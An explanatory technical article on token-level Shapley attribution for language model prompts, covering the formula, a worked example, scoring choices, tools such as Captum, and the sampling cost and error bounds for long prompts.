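# Token-level Shapley attribution for large language models: why it is costly and how it can mislead

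## What a token-level Shapley attribution is

A token-level Shapley attribution divides credit for a language model's output among the tokens of the prompt by giving each token a number. These numbers are Shapley values, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a group's joint gain among its members. Applied to a prompt, they are meant to measure how far each token pushed the model towards its output or away from it.

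A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* uses the question "Is this the Krusty Krab?", which has eight tokens because "Krusty" and "Krab" each split in two. Given these tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary (about 200,000 for GPT-5) comes next. In the post's example, "No" was the most probable, at about 36%. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps many times to produce a long answer. The model can therefore be seen as a classifier in which each vocabulary token is a class. For any one class, such as "No", one can ask how much each of the eight input tokens raised or lowered its probability.

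People have practical reasons to ask. One is debugging: Kancharla (2026), in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, describes practitioners who need to find out whether a model relies on meaningful patterns or on spurious correlations. Another is auditing. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, show two requests for legal advice. In one, the answer depends mostly on the alleged crime. In the other it is sensitive to the person's name, which should make no difference, and an auditor who saw this would look further. (Their own technique is not a Shapley method. It swaps each token for a close neighbour and compares the spread of answers before and after.)

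Readers also want to check an answer against its sources. In *TokenShapley*, Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe a model that recommends a medicine based on a medical database. The answer mentions a benefit ("migraine frequency") and a risk ("liver toxicity"), and a single cited sentence may support only one of them.

### The game and the formula

Shapley values are defined for games, so applying them to a prompt requires treating the prompt as a game. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain the idea with a company whose profit on a given day depends on which employees come to work. The owner knows the profit for every possible set of employees and must decide how much each employee should get.

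Each token in the prompt is a player, meaning a part of the input that can be present or absent. A coalition S is a subset of the players that stays in the prompt after the others are removed. The score v(S) is a number measured on the model's output when only S remains, such as the probability of the word "No". The marginal contribution of token i to a coalition S is the change in the score when i joins it, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

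Chen and colleagues stress that a machine-learning model is not itself a game. A game has a score for every subset of players, while a model requires a complete input, so someone must decide what the model receives when a token is absent. The simplest rule is to delete the token and close the gap.

Write N for the set of all n tokens. The Shapley value of token i is then

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

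where |S| is the number of tokens in S and the exclamation mark stands for a factorial (3! = 3 × 2 × 1). The sum runs over every coalition that does not contain i. An equivalent form runs over joining orders. Imagine the tokens entering an empty prompt one at a time, and let P be the set of tokens that enter before i in the order π:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\bigl[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\})-v(P_i^{\pi})\bigr]$$

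This is the average of i's marginal contribution over all n! joining orders. The two forms agree because, for a given coalition S, the tokens ahead of i are exactly those in S in |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! of the orders. The members of S can join in any order before i, and the remaining tokens can join in any order after it. A token keeps its original position in the sentence regardless of when it joins.

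Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Here "at random" means that, in a game with n players, every coalition size from zero to n − 1 gets the same total weight, and coalitions of the same size share that weight equally. Giving every coalition the same weight instead produces the Banzhaf value.

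### A prompt of three tokens

This example uses the prompt "not too bad" and a model that answers any text with "positive" or "negative". The score is the probability, in percent, of "positive", and absent tokens are deleted. The three tokens form eight coalitions. The scores below are invented.

| Tokens kept | Score v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 50 |
| not | 44 |
| too | 50 |
| bad | 8 |
| not too | 44 |
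| not bad | 68 |
| too bad | 14 |
| not too bad | 74 |

There are six orders in which the tokens can join, and each gives every token one marginal contribution.

| Joining order | not | too | bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, too, bad | −6 | 0 | +30 |
| not, bad, too | −6 | +6 | +24 |
| too, not, bad | −6 | 0 | +30 |
| too, bad, not | +60 | 0 | −36 |
| bad, not, too | +60 | +6 | −42 |
| bad, too, not | +60 | +6 | −42 |
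| Average (Shapley value) | +27 | +3 | −6 |

The subset form gives the same result with less repetition. For "not", the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each coalition of one token, and 1/3 for the coalition of two. The value is therefore (44 − 50)/3 + (44 − 50)/6 + (68 − 8)/6 + (74 − 14)/3 = 27.

The three Shapley values add up to 24, the difference between the empty prompt's 50 and the full prompt's 74. The leave-one-out scores, which measure the drop when one token is removed from the full prompt, are 60 for "not", 6 for "too" and 30 for "bad", and they add up to 96. The two methods also give "bad" opposite signs. Its leave-one-out score is positive because removing it from the full prompt lowers the probability of "positive". Its Shapley value is negative because in half of the joining orders it is added before "not" and sharply lowers that probability.

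### Why this average and no other

Four axioms single out the Shapley value:

- Efficiency: the values of all tokens add up to the score of the full prompt minus the score of the empty one.
- Symmetry: two tokens that would contribute equally to every coalition containing neither of them get equal values.
- Null player: a token that never changes the score gets zero.
- Additivity: if a score is the sum of two other scores, each token's value is the sum of its values under those two.

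*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains why only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms. Any score can be broken down into bonuses, positive or negative, each of which belongs to one group of tokens and applies only when the whole group is present. By the null-player axiom, tokens outside a group get none of its bonus. By symmetry and efficiency, tokens inside the group split it equally. By additivity, each token's attribution is the sum of its shares. In the example, the bonuses are −6 for "not", −42 for "bad", +66 for "not" and "bad" together, and +6 for "too" and "bad" together. So "not" gets −6 + 33 = 27, and "bad" gets −42 + 33 + 3 = −6.

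Efficiency needs a small adjustment for language models. Game theorists usually set the worth of the empty coalition at zero, because with no players there is no payoff. A language model still produces output for an empty prompt, so Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, measure the model's behaviour on that prompt and use it as the baseline. They also point out that the full set of guarantees requires a fixed score for each coalition, but a language model that samples its words can give a different answer every time.

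The four axioms determine only how to divide a given v. Two people who choose different scores, or different ways of removing a token, can both satisfy all four and get different attributions.

### From game theory to prompts

Shapley published the value in 1953, in *A value for n-person games* (reprinted 2009). Game theory assumes that players can put a value on every prospect they face, including having to play another game, so it needed a way to measure what a game is worth to each player. Shapley was solving that problem, which is unrelated to explanation. His version had three axioms. In Sobolev's statement of them, in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, the efficiency axiom also covers null players. Later authors usually give null players a separate axiom.

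Shapley values were applied to machine learning well before current language models. Sarpong and Commey credit Štrumbelj and Kononenko with treating a classifier's input features as players and sampling coalitions instead of evaluating all of them. A related framework, Quantitative Input Influence, separated the definition of influence from the method of estimating it.

The version most people now use is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They observed that six existing methods all explained a prediction as a base value plus one number for each feature present. They then required three properties. The numbers must add up to the model's actual output, and a feature missing from the input must get zero. The third property, consistency, requires that if a model changes and a feature's marginal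 contribution does not shrink, whichever other features are present, the feature's number must not shrink either. Only Shapley values have all three properties, so any other attribution of this form must lack either the correct total or consistency. The theorem is sound, but it applies to a fixed v. SHAP defines v as the model's expected output given the features that are present. Because that is hard to compute, Lundberg and Lee offered approximations, one of which treats the features as independent.

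Few features depend on one another as much as the words in a sentence do. Researchers have nonetheless applied Shapley attribution to prompts. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024), for example, estimates the values by random sampling, while Naudot and colleagues allow the players to be tokens, sentences or concepts.

### Perturbation methods and gradient methods

Shapley attribution, as applied to prompts, is usually a perturbation method, which changes the input and measures how the output changes. A user only needs to send altered prompts and read the results. Gradient methods use the model's internals, where each token is represented by a list of numbers called its embedding. They compute the rate at which the output score changes as each of those numbers changes. *Noiser* (2025) describes the usual last step, which is to combine the rates for each embedding into one figure per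 token. Integrated Gradients, a widely used variant, accumulates the rates along a straight line from a neutral baseline input to the real one. Other methods measure importance by the attention weights, the numbers that control how the model mixes information between tokens.

Gradients and attention weights are available only to someone who can run the model's own code. Companies that sell access through an API, an interface that takes in prompts and returns text, generally don't provide either, as *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) points out. Perturbation methods work without them but require many runs of the model. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) counts SHAP among the computationally demanding methods for this reason, but also notes that gradient methods can become less effective in large models.

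When a model's weights are available, another attribution method may be a better first choice than Shapley values. Kancharla compared Integrated Gradients, an attention method and a form of SHAP on DistilBERT, a small model trained to label short English sentences as positive or negative. Integrated Gradients gave the most stable results and highlighted words like "wonderful". The SHAP scores varied between runs and with the choice of background data, while the attention method often highlighted punctuation and the marker at the start of the input. This is weak evidence about present-day models, because the comparison was qualitative and Kancharla counted an explanation as faithful if the highlighted words could plausibly have influenced the prediction, which measures how convincing the explanation looks.

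### The case for the method

People who use token-level Shapley attribution cite its axioms first. Horovicz and Goldshmidt call the framework rigorous and value how it accounts for context, since it tests a token alongside many different sets of other tokens. This is an advantage over leave-one-out. Suppose a prompt gives the same date twice, and either mention is enough for a correct answer. Removing either one alone doesn't change the answer, so leave-one-out gives both mentions zero credit, even though the answer depends entirely on the date. Shapley values give each mention half the credit.

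Token-level Shapley attribution is also practical for users who cannot see a model's gradients. A hospital or law firm that rents a model through an API, for example, can still vary its own prompts.

Xiao and colleagues argue that attribution to whole sentences is too coarse when a reader wants the evidence for one number, year or name. On two benchmarks, their token-level method was 11 to 23% more accurate than earlier ones. Unusually, it computes exact Shapley values for a simple predictor that looks up similar passages in the source text, instead of rerunning the language model on altered prompts. The accuracy gain supports the usefulness of fine-grained attribution, but it is less direct evidence that the scores describe the language model itself.

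### What the user has to choose

"There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method", Sarpong and Commey write, and for a prompt the assumptions enter through a handful of decisions.

Computing Shapley values requires a score, so choosing one is the first step. In the "not too bad" example, the score was the probability of one word, but most answers are longer. *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* gives an example with an eight-token question and a six-token answer. Explaining each output token separately produces 48 numbers, one for each pair of input and output tokens. The alternative is to reduce the whole answer to a single score, such as its similarity to the original answer.

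The removal rule can change the result just as much. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. If an absent input counts as 0, each input gets half the credit. If the first input counts as 1 even when absent, while the second still counts as 0, the second gets all the credit. Both answers are valid, but they measure the change from different starting points. In a prompt, the user can delete a token or replace it with another, and either may leave a text unlike anything the model normally reads.

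Three tokens needed eight model calls, and each further token doubles the count, so 20 tokens need 1,048,576. Sarpong and Commey consider exact computation generally infeasible beyond about 20 tokens. For longer inputs, users estimate the attributions from a sample of coalitions, which takes at least a couple of hundred calls according to *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*.

A player can also be a group of tokens. The same post shows "Palm Coast", which is three tokens long, switched on and off as one unit, and suggests doing the same with sentences or paragraphs. A prompt of 400 tokens in 20 sentences can be treated as a game with 400 players, one per token, or 20 players, one per sentence.

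## Choosing the score when the output is a written answer

A classifier supplies the score for each coalition directly, as the probability of the class it chose. A language model that writes a 50-token answer makes 50 predictions, each of which depends on the tokens before it. For a prompt x and an answer of T tokens, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

$$P(\text{answer}\mid x)=P(w_1\mid x)\,P(w_2\mid x,w_1)\cdots P(w_T\mid x,w_1,\dots,w_{T-1})$$

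Here w<sub>1</sub> is the answer's first token, w<sub>2</sub> its second, and so on. The user has to decide which part of this process to turn into v(S), and most tools use one of three scores.

| Score | Question it answers | Work for each coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of one token | Which prompt tokens made this word more or less likely at this point? | One pass through the model |
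| Log-probability of the original answer, held fixed | Which prompt tokens made this exact text more or less likely? | One pass over the altered prompt and the answer together |
| Similarity between the original answer and a new one | Which prompt tokens change the text the model writes? | A full generation, one step per token, and then a comparison |

### One token

A one-token score suits a yes-or-no answer, a class label, or a single name or figure that a reader wants to trace. The SHAP library, for example, can score the ten most probable next tokens by their log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the token's probability.

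The scale matters even for a single token. A model computes a raw number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Removing a word from the prompt can therefore raise the logit of "Paris" but lower its probability, if the logit of "London" rises more. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, attributed the same output tokens by logit, by log-probability and by probability. The three rankings of prompt tokens agreed only moderately, with rank correlations between 0.47 and 0.62, where 1 means identical rankings.

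Nguyen used Integrated Gradients, but the scale affects Shapley values too. Taking the natural logarithm of the invented scores for "not too bad" changes the values for "not", "too" and "bad" from +27, +3 and −6 to +0.85, +0.12 and −0.58. Because the units differ, only the relative sizes are comparable. The value for "bad" is less than a quarter the size of the value for "not" on the probability scale, and about two-thirds its size on the logarithmic scale. The relative size of "bad" grows because logarithms measure ratios, and adding "bad" to the empty prompt cuts the probability of "positive" more than sixfold, from 50% to 8%.

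A user can also ask why the model wrote one token instead of a particular alternative, by scoring the difference between their log-probabilities. Nguyen cites Yin and Neubig, who found that such contrasts give different and more interpretable attributions.

### The original answer, held fixed

To explain a whole answer, the user can keep its text unchanged, append it to each altered prompt and add up the log-probabilities of its tokens. This is called teacher forcing. Because the answer already exists, the model can compute the probability of every token in one pass, whereas writing a new answer of 200 tokens takes 200 steps.

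Using the logarithm avoids very small numbers. If a model gives each of 100 answer tokens a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole answer is about 0.00003. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) divides the summed log-probability by the number of answer tokens. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) then converts this average back into a probability, which would be 0.9 in the example. Dividing by the length shrinks every Shapley value by the same factor, so the ranking of the prompt tokens stays the same, but converting back to a probability can change it.

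Researchers also use fixed-answer scores outside Shapley attribution. *LLM attribution analysis across different fine-tuning strategies and model scales* (2026) removes words from a building regulation one at a time and measures how much the log-probability of a whole Python script changes. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares the log-probability of a response with and without the information from one prompt token. A Shapley method applies the same kind of score to larger coalitions.

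Summed log-probabilities also fit the additivity axiom. A prompt token's Shapley value for the whole answer is the sum of its values for the individual answer tokens, so a user can compute the grid of token-by-token values once and add up any part of it. But the total can hide strong effects that cancel out. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the prompt introduces Dave, a lawyer from Palm Coast, Florida, and stops just before his interests. The answer is "playing golf, hiking, and cooking." The sampled Shapley values for "Palm Coast" were +1.08 for golf, −0.88 for hiking and −0.27 for cooking. They add up to −0.07, which would suggest that the city hardly mattered, although no other part of the prompt had a larger effect on golf or hiking.

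### How Captum sets its target

Captum is an open-source library for explaining models built with PyTorch, a machine-learning framework. The user can supply the answer to explain. Otherwise, according to Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes*, the model generates one by always taking the most probable token, up to 25 tokens by default. In Captum's source code, the perturbation methods then alter the prompt, append the answer's tokens one by one without changing them, and sum their log-probabilities. Captum computes sampled Shapley values for both the whole answer and each of its tokens.

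By default, Captum takes a separate step for each answer token to reproduce real generation closely, so a run takes as many steps as writing the answer would. The user can switch to a single pass over the prompt and answer, which is faster but may give slightly different logits.

The target can be text the model didn't write. In Captum's *Llama2 LLM Attribution*, a tutorial that uses the same prompt about Dave, the model continued with "travel, golf, and hiking". The tutorial then attributes a different text, "playing guitar, hiking, and spending time with his family." This helps show what would make a certain answer more likely, but it doesn't explain the answer the user received.

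Captum's main alternative to log-probability is plain probability. Miglani and colleagues also describe custom scores, such as the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over possible tokens. But Captum's current perturbation class lists only probability and log-probability.

### Influence that passes through the answer

Holding the answer fixed makes its later tokens easier to predict. Suppose a prompt lists two prices, 12 and 30, and the model answers "The sum is 42. You should pay 42." With this answer held fixed, removing "30" from the prompt may barely change the probability of the second "42", because the model can predict it from the first, even though it needed that price to work out the sum.

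Nguyen argues that an attribution has no definite meaning until its user has specified five things, which together form an "Attribution Contract":

- Score: the quantity to explain, such as a logit or a log-probability.
- Conditioning: what stays fixed while the method varies the rest.
- Output: the token or passage to explain.
- Process: how the model generates text, for example one token after another.
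- Eligible features: the parts that can receive credit, which in a Shapley attribution are the players.

In Nguyen's example, a model is asked to translate "The dog is black." into French and answers "Le chien est noir." If every earlier token can receive credit for "noir", most of the credit goes to "Le chien est", because those words help predict the next one. If the French words stay fixed and only prompt tokens can receive credit, most of it goes to "black". One can also explain the whole French sentence in terms of the prompt. The model, text and attribution method are the same in all three cases, but the attributions differ because the cases differ in which tokens can receive credit or which part of the output is being explained.

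Nguyen then measured how much attribution the model's own words receive. OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, wrote answers of up to 16 tokens to 120 questions from Natural Questions, a public question-answering dataset. When all earlier tokens were eligible, the tokens the model had already generated received 29% of the absolute attribution on average. The question received 25%, and the system prompt, which holds general instructions, received 10%. The remaining 36% went to formatting tokens, much of it to the marker at the start of the input.

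Someone who sees such a result might conclude that the prompt mattered little, which Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. For example, a developer might find a false statement in a model's summary and see that the attribution for the false word goes mainly to the summary's preceding words. The developer might then decide that the source document played no part and try to fix the way the model generates text. But the attribution only shows which tokens helped to predict the next one. To find out what in the document led to the error, the developer has to hold the summary's earlier words fixed and divide the credit among the document's tokens. When Nguyen made this kind of change in the test, the new ranking of the prompt tokens had a correlation of 0.63 with the original, and on average only 56% of the top five tokens stayed the same.

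All of Nguyen's attributions come from Integrated Gradients, so the 29% figure doesn't measure the accuracy of Shapley sampling. It is relevant to the choice of score and players, which is made before any sampling. A Shapley attribution that treats only prompt tokens as players gives the answer's tokens no credit, so this form of the fallacy cannot arise. But the "empty" input for the second "42" still contains "The sum is 42. You should pay", so the values add up only to what the prompt contributes beyond those words.

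Nguyen groups Captum with tools that can assign credit to the model's earlier output, but this doesn't match Captum's code very well. Its perturbation methods vary only the prompt, and its gradient methods compute shares for earlier output tokens but then discard them.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, try to recover the influence that passes through the answer. Their method, CAGE, first attributes each generated token to everything before it, sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. It then passes the credit of generated tokens back to the tokens that influenced them. In the price example, suppose 90% of the credit for the second "42" goes to the first "42" and 10% to the question, while the credit for the first "42" is split equally between the two prices. Each price then gets 45% of the credit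 for the second "42", compared with zero in the direct scores.

On small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, CAGE made several attribution methods more faithful, with average gains of up to 40%. The tests used multi-step reasoning tasks, where indirect influence should matter most. But the scores CAGE produces are not Shapley values, even if it starts from Shapley values. CAGE also sets negative scores to zero, which removes the evidence that a token made the answer less likely. Walker and Ewetz defend this step by arguing that negative values would make the calculation unstable.

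Their criticism applies most clearly to explanations of one part of an answer, such as its conclusion. The summed log-probability is exact for measuring how the prompt affects the probability of the entire text, because it follows from the product formula.

### Comparing newly written answers

Many APIs return text without the probabilities that a fixed-answer score requires. The user can instead let the model write a new answer for each coalition and measure how similar that answer is to the original. Horovicz and Goldshmidt compare the words in the two answers, giving rare words more weight. Naudot and colleagues use a separate model to turn each answer into an embedding, here a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the whole text, and compare the two embeddings. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025)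 uses specialised measures for code and for text, which add to the running time.

Users care whether they would have received a different answer, and similarity scores describe this. But the result depends on what counts as similar. Suppose a prompt contains a leaflet with the sentence "This drug is not safe during pregnancy", and the model answers "No, the drug is not safe during pregnancy." A simple word-overlap score divides the number of shared words by the square root of the product of the two answers' lengths.

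| New answer | Shared words | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No, the drug is not safe during pregnancy. | 8 | 1.00 |
| Yes, the drug is safe during pregnancy. | 6 | 0.80 |
| Pregnant women should avoid it. | 0 | 0.00 |

The false answer scores 0.80 and the correct paraphrase scores zero. Suppose deleting "not" from the leaflet produces the false answer, and deleting "please" from the user's question produces the paraphrase. The leave-one-out scores are then 0.20 for "not" and 1.00 for "please". Giving rare words more weight would change the false answer's score, but the paraphrase would still score zero because it shares no words with the original.

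Measures based on meaning can recognise paraphrases, but they make the attribution depend on a second model. Horovicz and Goldshmidt suggest using a language model for the comparison. However, *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026) found that the similarity scores from such judges depend on where in a document the changed sentence appears, and that the pattern varies between judges. A prompt token that affects the beginning of an answer could therefore get more or less credit than one that affects the end, even if both change the meaning equally. When a model is available only through an API, the SHAP library's *Text to Text Explanation* estimates the log odds of the original answer with a text-similarity model, so the numbers partly reflect the similarity model's behaviour.

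### Random answers and the axioms

If the model samples its answers, the same coalition can get different scores on different runs. Naudot and colleagues worked out how this affects each Shapley axiom.

Efficiency fails if the model generates a new answer each time a coalition is scored. In a game with two tokens, a and b, the score of the coalition {a} has a weight of +½ in the formula for a and −½ in the formula for b. These terms cancel in the sum of the two values if the score is fixed. But with new answers, {a} might score 0.9 in the first formula and 0.7 in the second, and the sum is then off by 0.1.

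Symmetry and the null-player axiom hold only conditionally. A token gets zero if adding it never changes the observed score. When answers are sampled randomly, even a useless token rarely meets this condition, because the answers with and without it are separate draws. It usually gets a small positive or negative value by chance.

One remedy is to store the first answer for each coalition and reuse it whenever that coalition comes up again. Each coalition then has one fixed score, so all three axioms hold. With ten players, this also cuts the exact calculation from 10,240 model calls to 1,024. But Naudot and colleagues warn that reusing answers can make the model look less random than it is. Storing answers also doesn't remove the chance differences between coalitions, so a useless token can still get credit, and a fresh run may give it a different amount.

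Averaging over several answers for each coalition makes the values more stable. If each formula uses newly sampled answers, efficiency still won't hold exactly, but the error tends to shrink as the number of answers grows.

Always choosing the most probable token largely removes the randomness, but it can hide a prompt token's influence. If deleting the token lowers the probability of a word from 90% to 60%, the model still writes that word and the similarity score doesn't change, but the log-probability of the original answer falls. Computing that log-probability also requires no sampling once the original answer exists, although that answer may have been one of many the model could have written.

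### How far the scores agree

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared log-probability with five scores based only on text. They used two small models, one for summarising news articles and one for answering questions, and attributed the output to words, phrases and sentences. The rankings from log-probability had correlations of only 0.43 to 0.58 with those from the text-based scores. Some of the text-based scores agreed much more closely with each other. The correlation between embedding similarity and BERTScore, which compares texts through their token embeddings, was about 0.9.

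Low agreement alone doesn't show which score is better. Monteiro Paes and colleagues therefore removed the highest-ranked parts of the input and measured the change in the output with each of several scores. On each measure, the ranking produced with that same score usually did best, but the log-probability rankings did well on all of them. They recommend log-probability wherever it is available.

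However, in a survey of 88 machine-learning practitioners who judged highlighted passages in ten news articles, 57% thought the BERTScore explanations reflected the model better, against 35% for log-probability. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that such judgements measure how faithful an explanation seems, which may differ from how faithful it is. The survey is therefore a weak reason to give up log-probability when a model provides it. The case for BERTScore is stronger for models that return only text, because its rankings were also among the closest to those from log-probability.

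## How many model calls a prompt of several hundred tokens needs

An exact Shapley calculation needs the score of every coalition, and n tokens form 2<sup>n</sup> coalitions. Twelve tokens form 4,096 coalitions, which take about 34 minutes to score if the calls run one after another at half a second each. Thirty tokens would take 17 years. A prompt of 200 tokens has about 1.6 × 10<sup>60</sup> coalitions and one of 300 tokens about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, too many to score even with faster computers.

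### Exact values without scoring every coalition

For some models there is a shortcut. If a model simply adds up one number per feature, a feature's marginal contribution is the same in every coalition, so one coalition is enough. Decision trees also have fast exact algorithms. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, found fast algorithms for weighted automata, which process a sequence by multiplying together one matrix per symbol. Marzouk and Bassan (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, showed that for some models, including recurrent networks with only linear steps, many processors working in parallel can finish the calculation very quickly. (A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time.)

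The shortcut no longer works once a recurrent network includes ReLU, a non-linear step that replaces negative numbers with zero. Marzouk and colleagues proved that computing exact Shapley values for these networks is NP-hard or coNP-hard, depending on what replaces an absent symbol. In both cases, a fast algorithm would also quickly solve a large class of problems that have no known fast algorithm.

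One proof by Marzouk and colleagues uses weighted voting, in which each voter has a certain number of votes and a motion passes if the votes in favour reach a quota. Some voters can never change the result, and checking whether a given voter is one of them is known to be hard. Marzouk and colleagues showed how to build a recurrent network that reproduces any such vote, with one input symbol per voter. A symbol's Shapley value is above zero exactly when its voter can change some result, so a fast way to compute the value would also solve the voting problem quickly.

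These proofs don't cover transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and they describe the worst case, so particular networks can be easier. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that calculates upper and lower limits on the score for a whole group of coalitions at once, and splits the group only if the limits are too far apart. On a small image network with 64 players, and so more than 10<sup>19</sup> coalitions, it found the exact values in 34 seconds because the score was constant across many coalitions. On networks for tabular data, it reached exact values for up to 25 features. The method needs the network's weights, and *Verified SHAP* tests it only on small networks for images and tables. For a prompt of several hundred tokens, the practical option is to estimate the values.

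### Sampling joining orders

Permutation sampling averages over a random sample of joining orders instead of all n! of them. For a prompt of 300 tokens, it works as follows:

1. Shuffle the tokens into a random joining order.
2. Score the empty prompt.
3. Add the first token in the order, score the result, and credit the token with the change.
4. Add the next token in the same way, and continue until the prompt is complete.
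5. Draw a new order and repeat, then average each token's credits over all the orders.

For a 300-token prompt, each order of adding the tokens passes through 301 coalitions. The empty and full prompts are the same in every order, so each order needs 299 new calls. A hundred orders need about 30,000 calls, which take just over four hours at half a second each.

If each coalition has a fixed score, the estimates add up to the correct total even if the user draws only one order, because the changes along any order sum to the full prompt's score minus the empty prompt's. A correct total is therefore no evidence that the individual values are right. In the "not too bad" example, the order "not, too, bad" gives credits of −6, 0 and +30. These add up to the correct total of 24, but "not" and "bad" both have the wrong sign.

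Random orders sometimes lead to the same coalition twice, so software can store each coalition's score and reuse it. Tang, Mao and colleagues (2026) found in *CaSh* that nearly 15% of the calls in their experiments were repeats, and that storing scores cut the total running time by 8 to 29%. The saving is much smaller for a long prompt, because repeats occur mainly among coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full. With 300 tokens and 100 orders, the expected number of repeats is about 30 in 30,000 calls, not counting the empty and full prompts.

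### The bill

A coalition in a random order contains half the prompt on average, or 150 tokens, so 30,000 calls send about 4.5 million tokens to the model. If the model writes a new 50-token answer each time, the output adds another 1.5 million. Anthropic's list price for Claude Fable 5.2 is $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so the attribution costs $36 for input and $60 for output, or $96 in total. With one-token answers, the total would be about $37. A model that reasons at length before answering would cost more, since providers usually charge for the reasoning as output.

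Batching shortens the wait. The software can draw all the orders in advance, so no call depends on another's result. If it runs 50 altered prompts at a time and each batch takes as long as a single call, the total time falls from four hours to five minutes. The model still has to process the same 4.5 million tokens and write the same 1.5 million.

Submitting requests as a batch job may lower their price, but it doesn't reduce the number of calls. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* lists batch requests to Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, at half the standard price, and OpenAI also publishes separate batch rates.

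### How many orders are enough

A token's marginal contribution varies from one joining order to the next. Call the standard deviation of this variation σ. If the user draws m orders independently and averages the contributions, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\text{standard error}=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many orders.

Suppose the score rises from 0 for the empty prompt to 1 for the full one. The credits of the 300 tokens then sum to 1 and average 0.0033. If σ is 0.05, a hundred orders give a standard error of 0.005, which is larger than the average credit. Reducing the error to 0.001, still 30% of the average credit, takes (0.05/0.001)² = 2,500 orders, or 750,000 calls.

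| Orders | Model calls | Standard error | Time at half a second per call | Cost on Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7,500 | 0.010 | 1 hour | $24 |
| 100 | 30,000 | 0.005 | 4 hours | $96 |
| 400 | 120,000 | 0.0025 | 17 hours | $384 |
| 2,500 | 750,000 | 0.001 | 4 days | $2,400 |

The result depends heavily on σ, whose value is an assumption. If every token added exactly 0.0033 to every coalition, σ would be zero and a single order would be enough. Suppose instead that the score jumps from 0 to 1 at one point in each order, because the model switches from a wrong answer to the right one, and that each token is equally likely to cause the jump. Each token then contributes 1 in one order out of 300 and 0 in the rest, so σ is 0.058. It can be larger still when a token's effect changes sign. In the "not too bad" example, "not" contributes −6 in half of the orders and +60 in the other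 half, so its σ is 33, more than its Shapley value of 27.

Important tokens are easier to find. If one token causes the jump in 30% of the orders, a hundred orders estimate its share as 0.30 with a standard error of about 0.05, which is clearly above zero. A hundred orders may therefore be enough to pick out a few dominant tokens, but not to rank the rest reliably. A user who calls a token important whenever its 95% confidence interval excludes zero will also flag about 15 out of 300 irrelevant tokens by chance, assuming their estimates are noisy.

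A similar problem arises when people use Shapley values to value training data. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) shows that, under certain conditions, the value of one data point shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n as the number of data points n grows. The error of an estimate can therefore approach zero and still be large compared with the value.

The user can estimate the standard errors during sampling and stop once they are small enough. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) suggests stopping when the largest standard error falls below a set fraction of the gap between the highest and lowest values. If the top token has a value of 0.3, the lowest value is near zero and the threshold is 1%, sampling stops at a standard error of 0.003. That error is small compared with the top token's value but nearly as large as the mean share, so it is worth printing the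 standard errors next to the values.

### Worst-case guarantees

The calculation above needs a value for σ, which the user doesn't know in advance. Hoeffding's inequality avoids this by using only the range of possible contributions. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, every marginal contribution lies between −1 and 1. The chance that the average for one token is off by ε or more is then at most 2exp(−mε²/2). Adding up this chance for all n tokens, and requiring the sum to be at most δ, gives

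$$m\ \ge\ \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}$$

For an error below 0.01 on all 300 tokens with 95% confidence, the guarantee requires 20,000 × ln(12,000), or about 188,000, orders and 56 million calls. If σ is 0.05 for every token, about 350 orders are enough. The guarantee requires more because it has to hold even if every token's contributions range from −1 to 1. An error of 0.01 is three times the mean share, so even with 56 million calls the guarantee is too loose for most tokens.

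*Adalina* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) lowers the bound by limiting the length of a single vector of all tokens' errors, instead of adding up a separate risk for each token. It also uses each scored coalition to update the estimates of all tokens. For 300 tokens and scores between 0 and 1, its formula gives about 330,000 calls for a typical error of 0.01 with 95% confidence, and about 33 million for a typical error of 0.001. Some individual tokens may have larger errors, so this guarantee is weaker than the Hoeffding bound.

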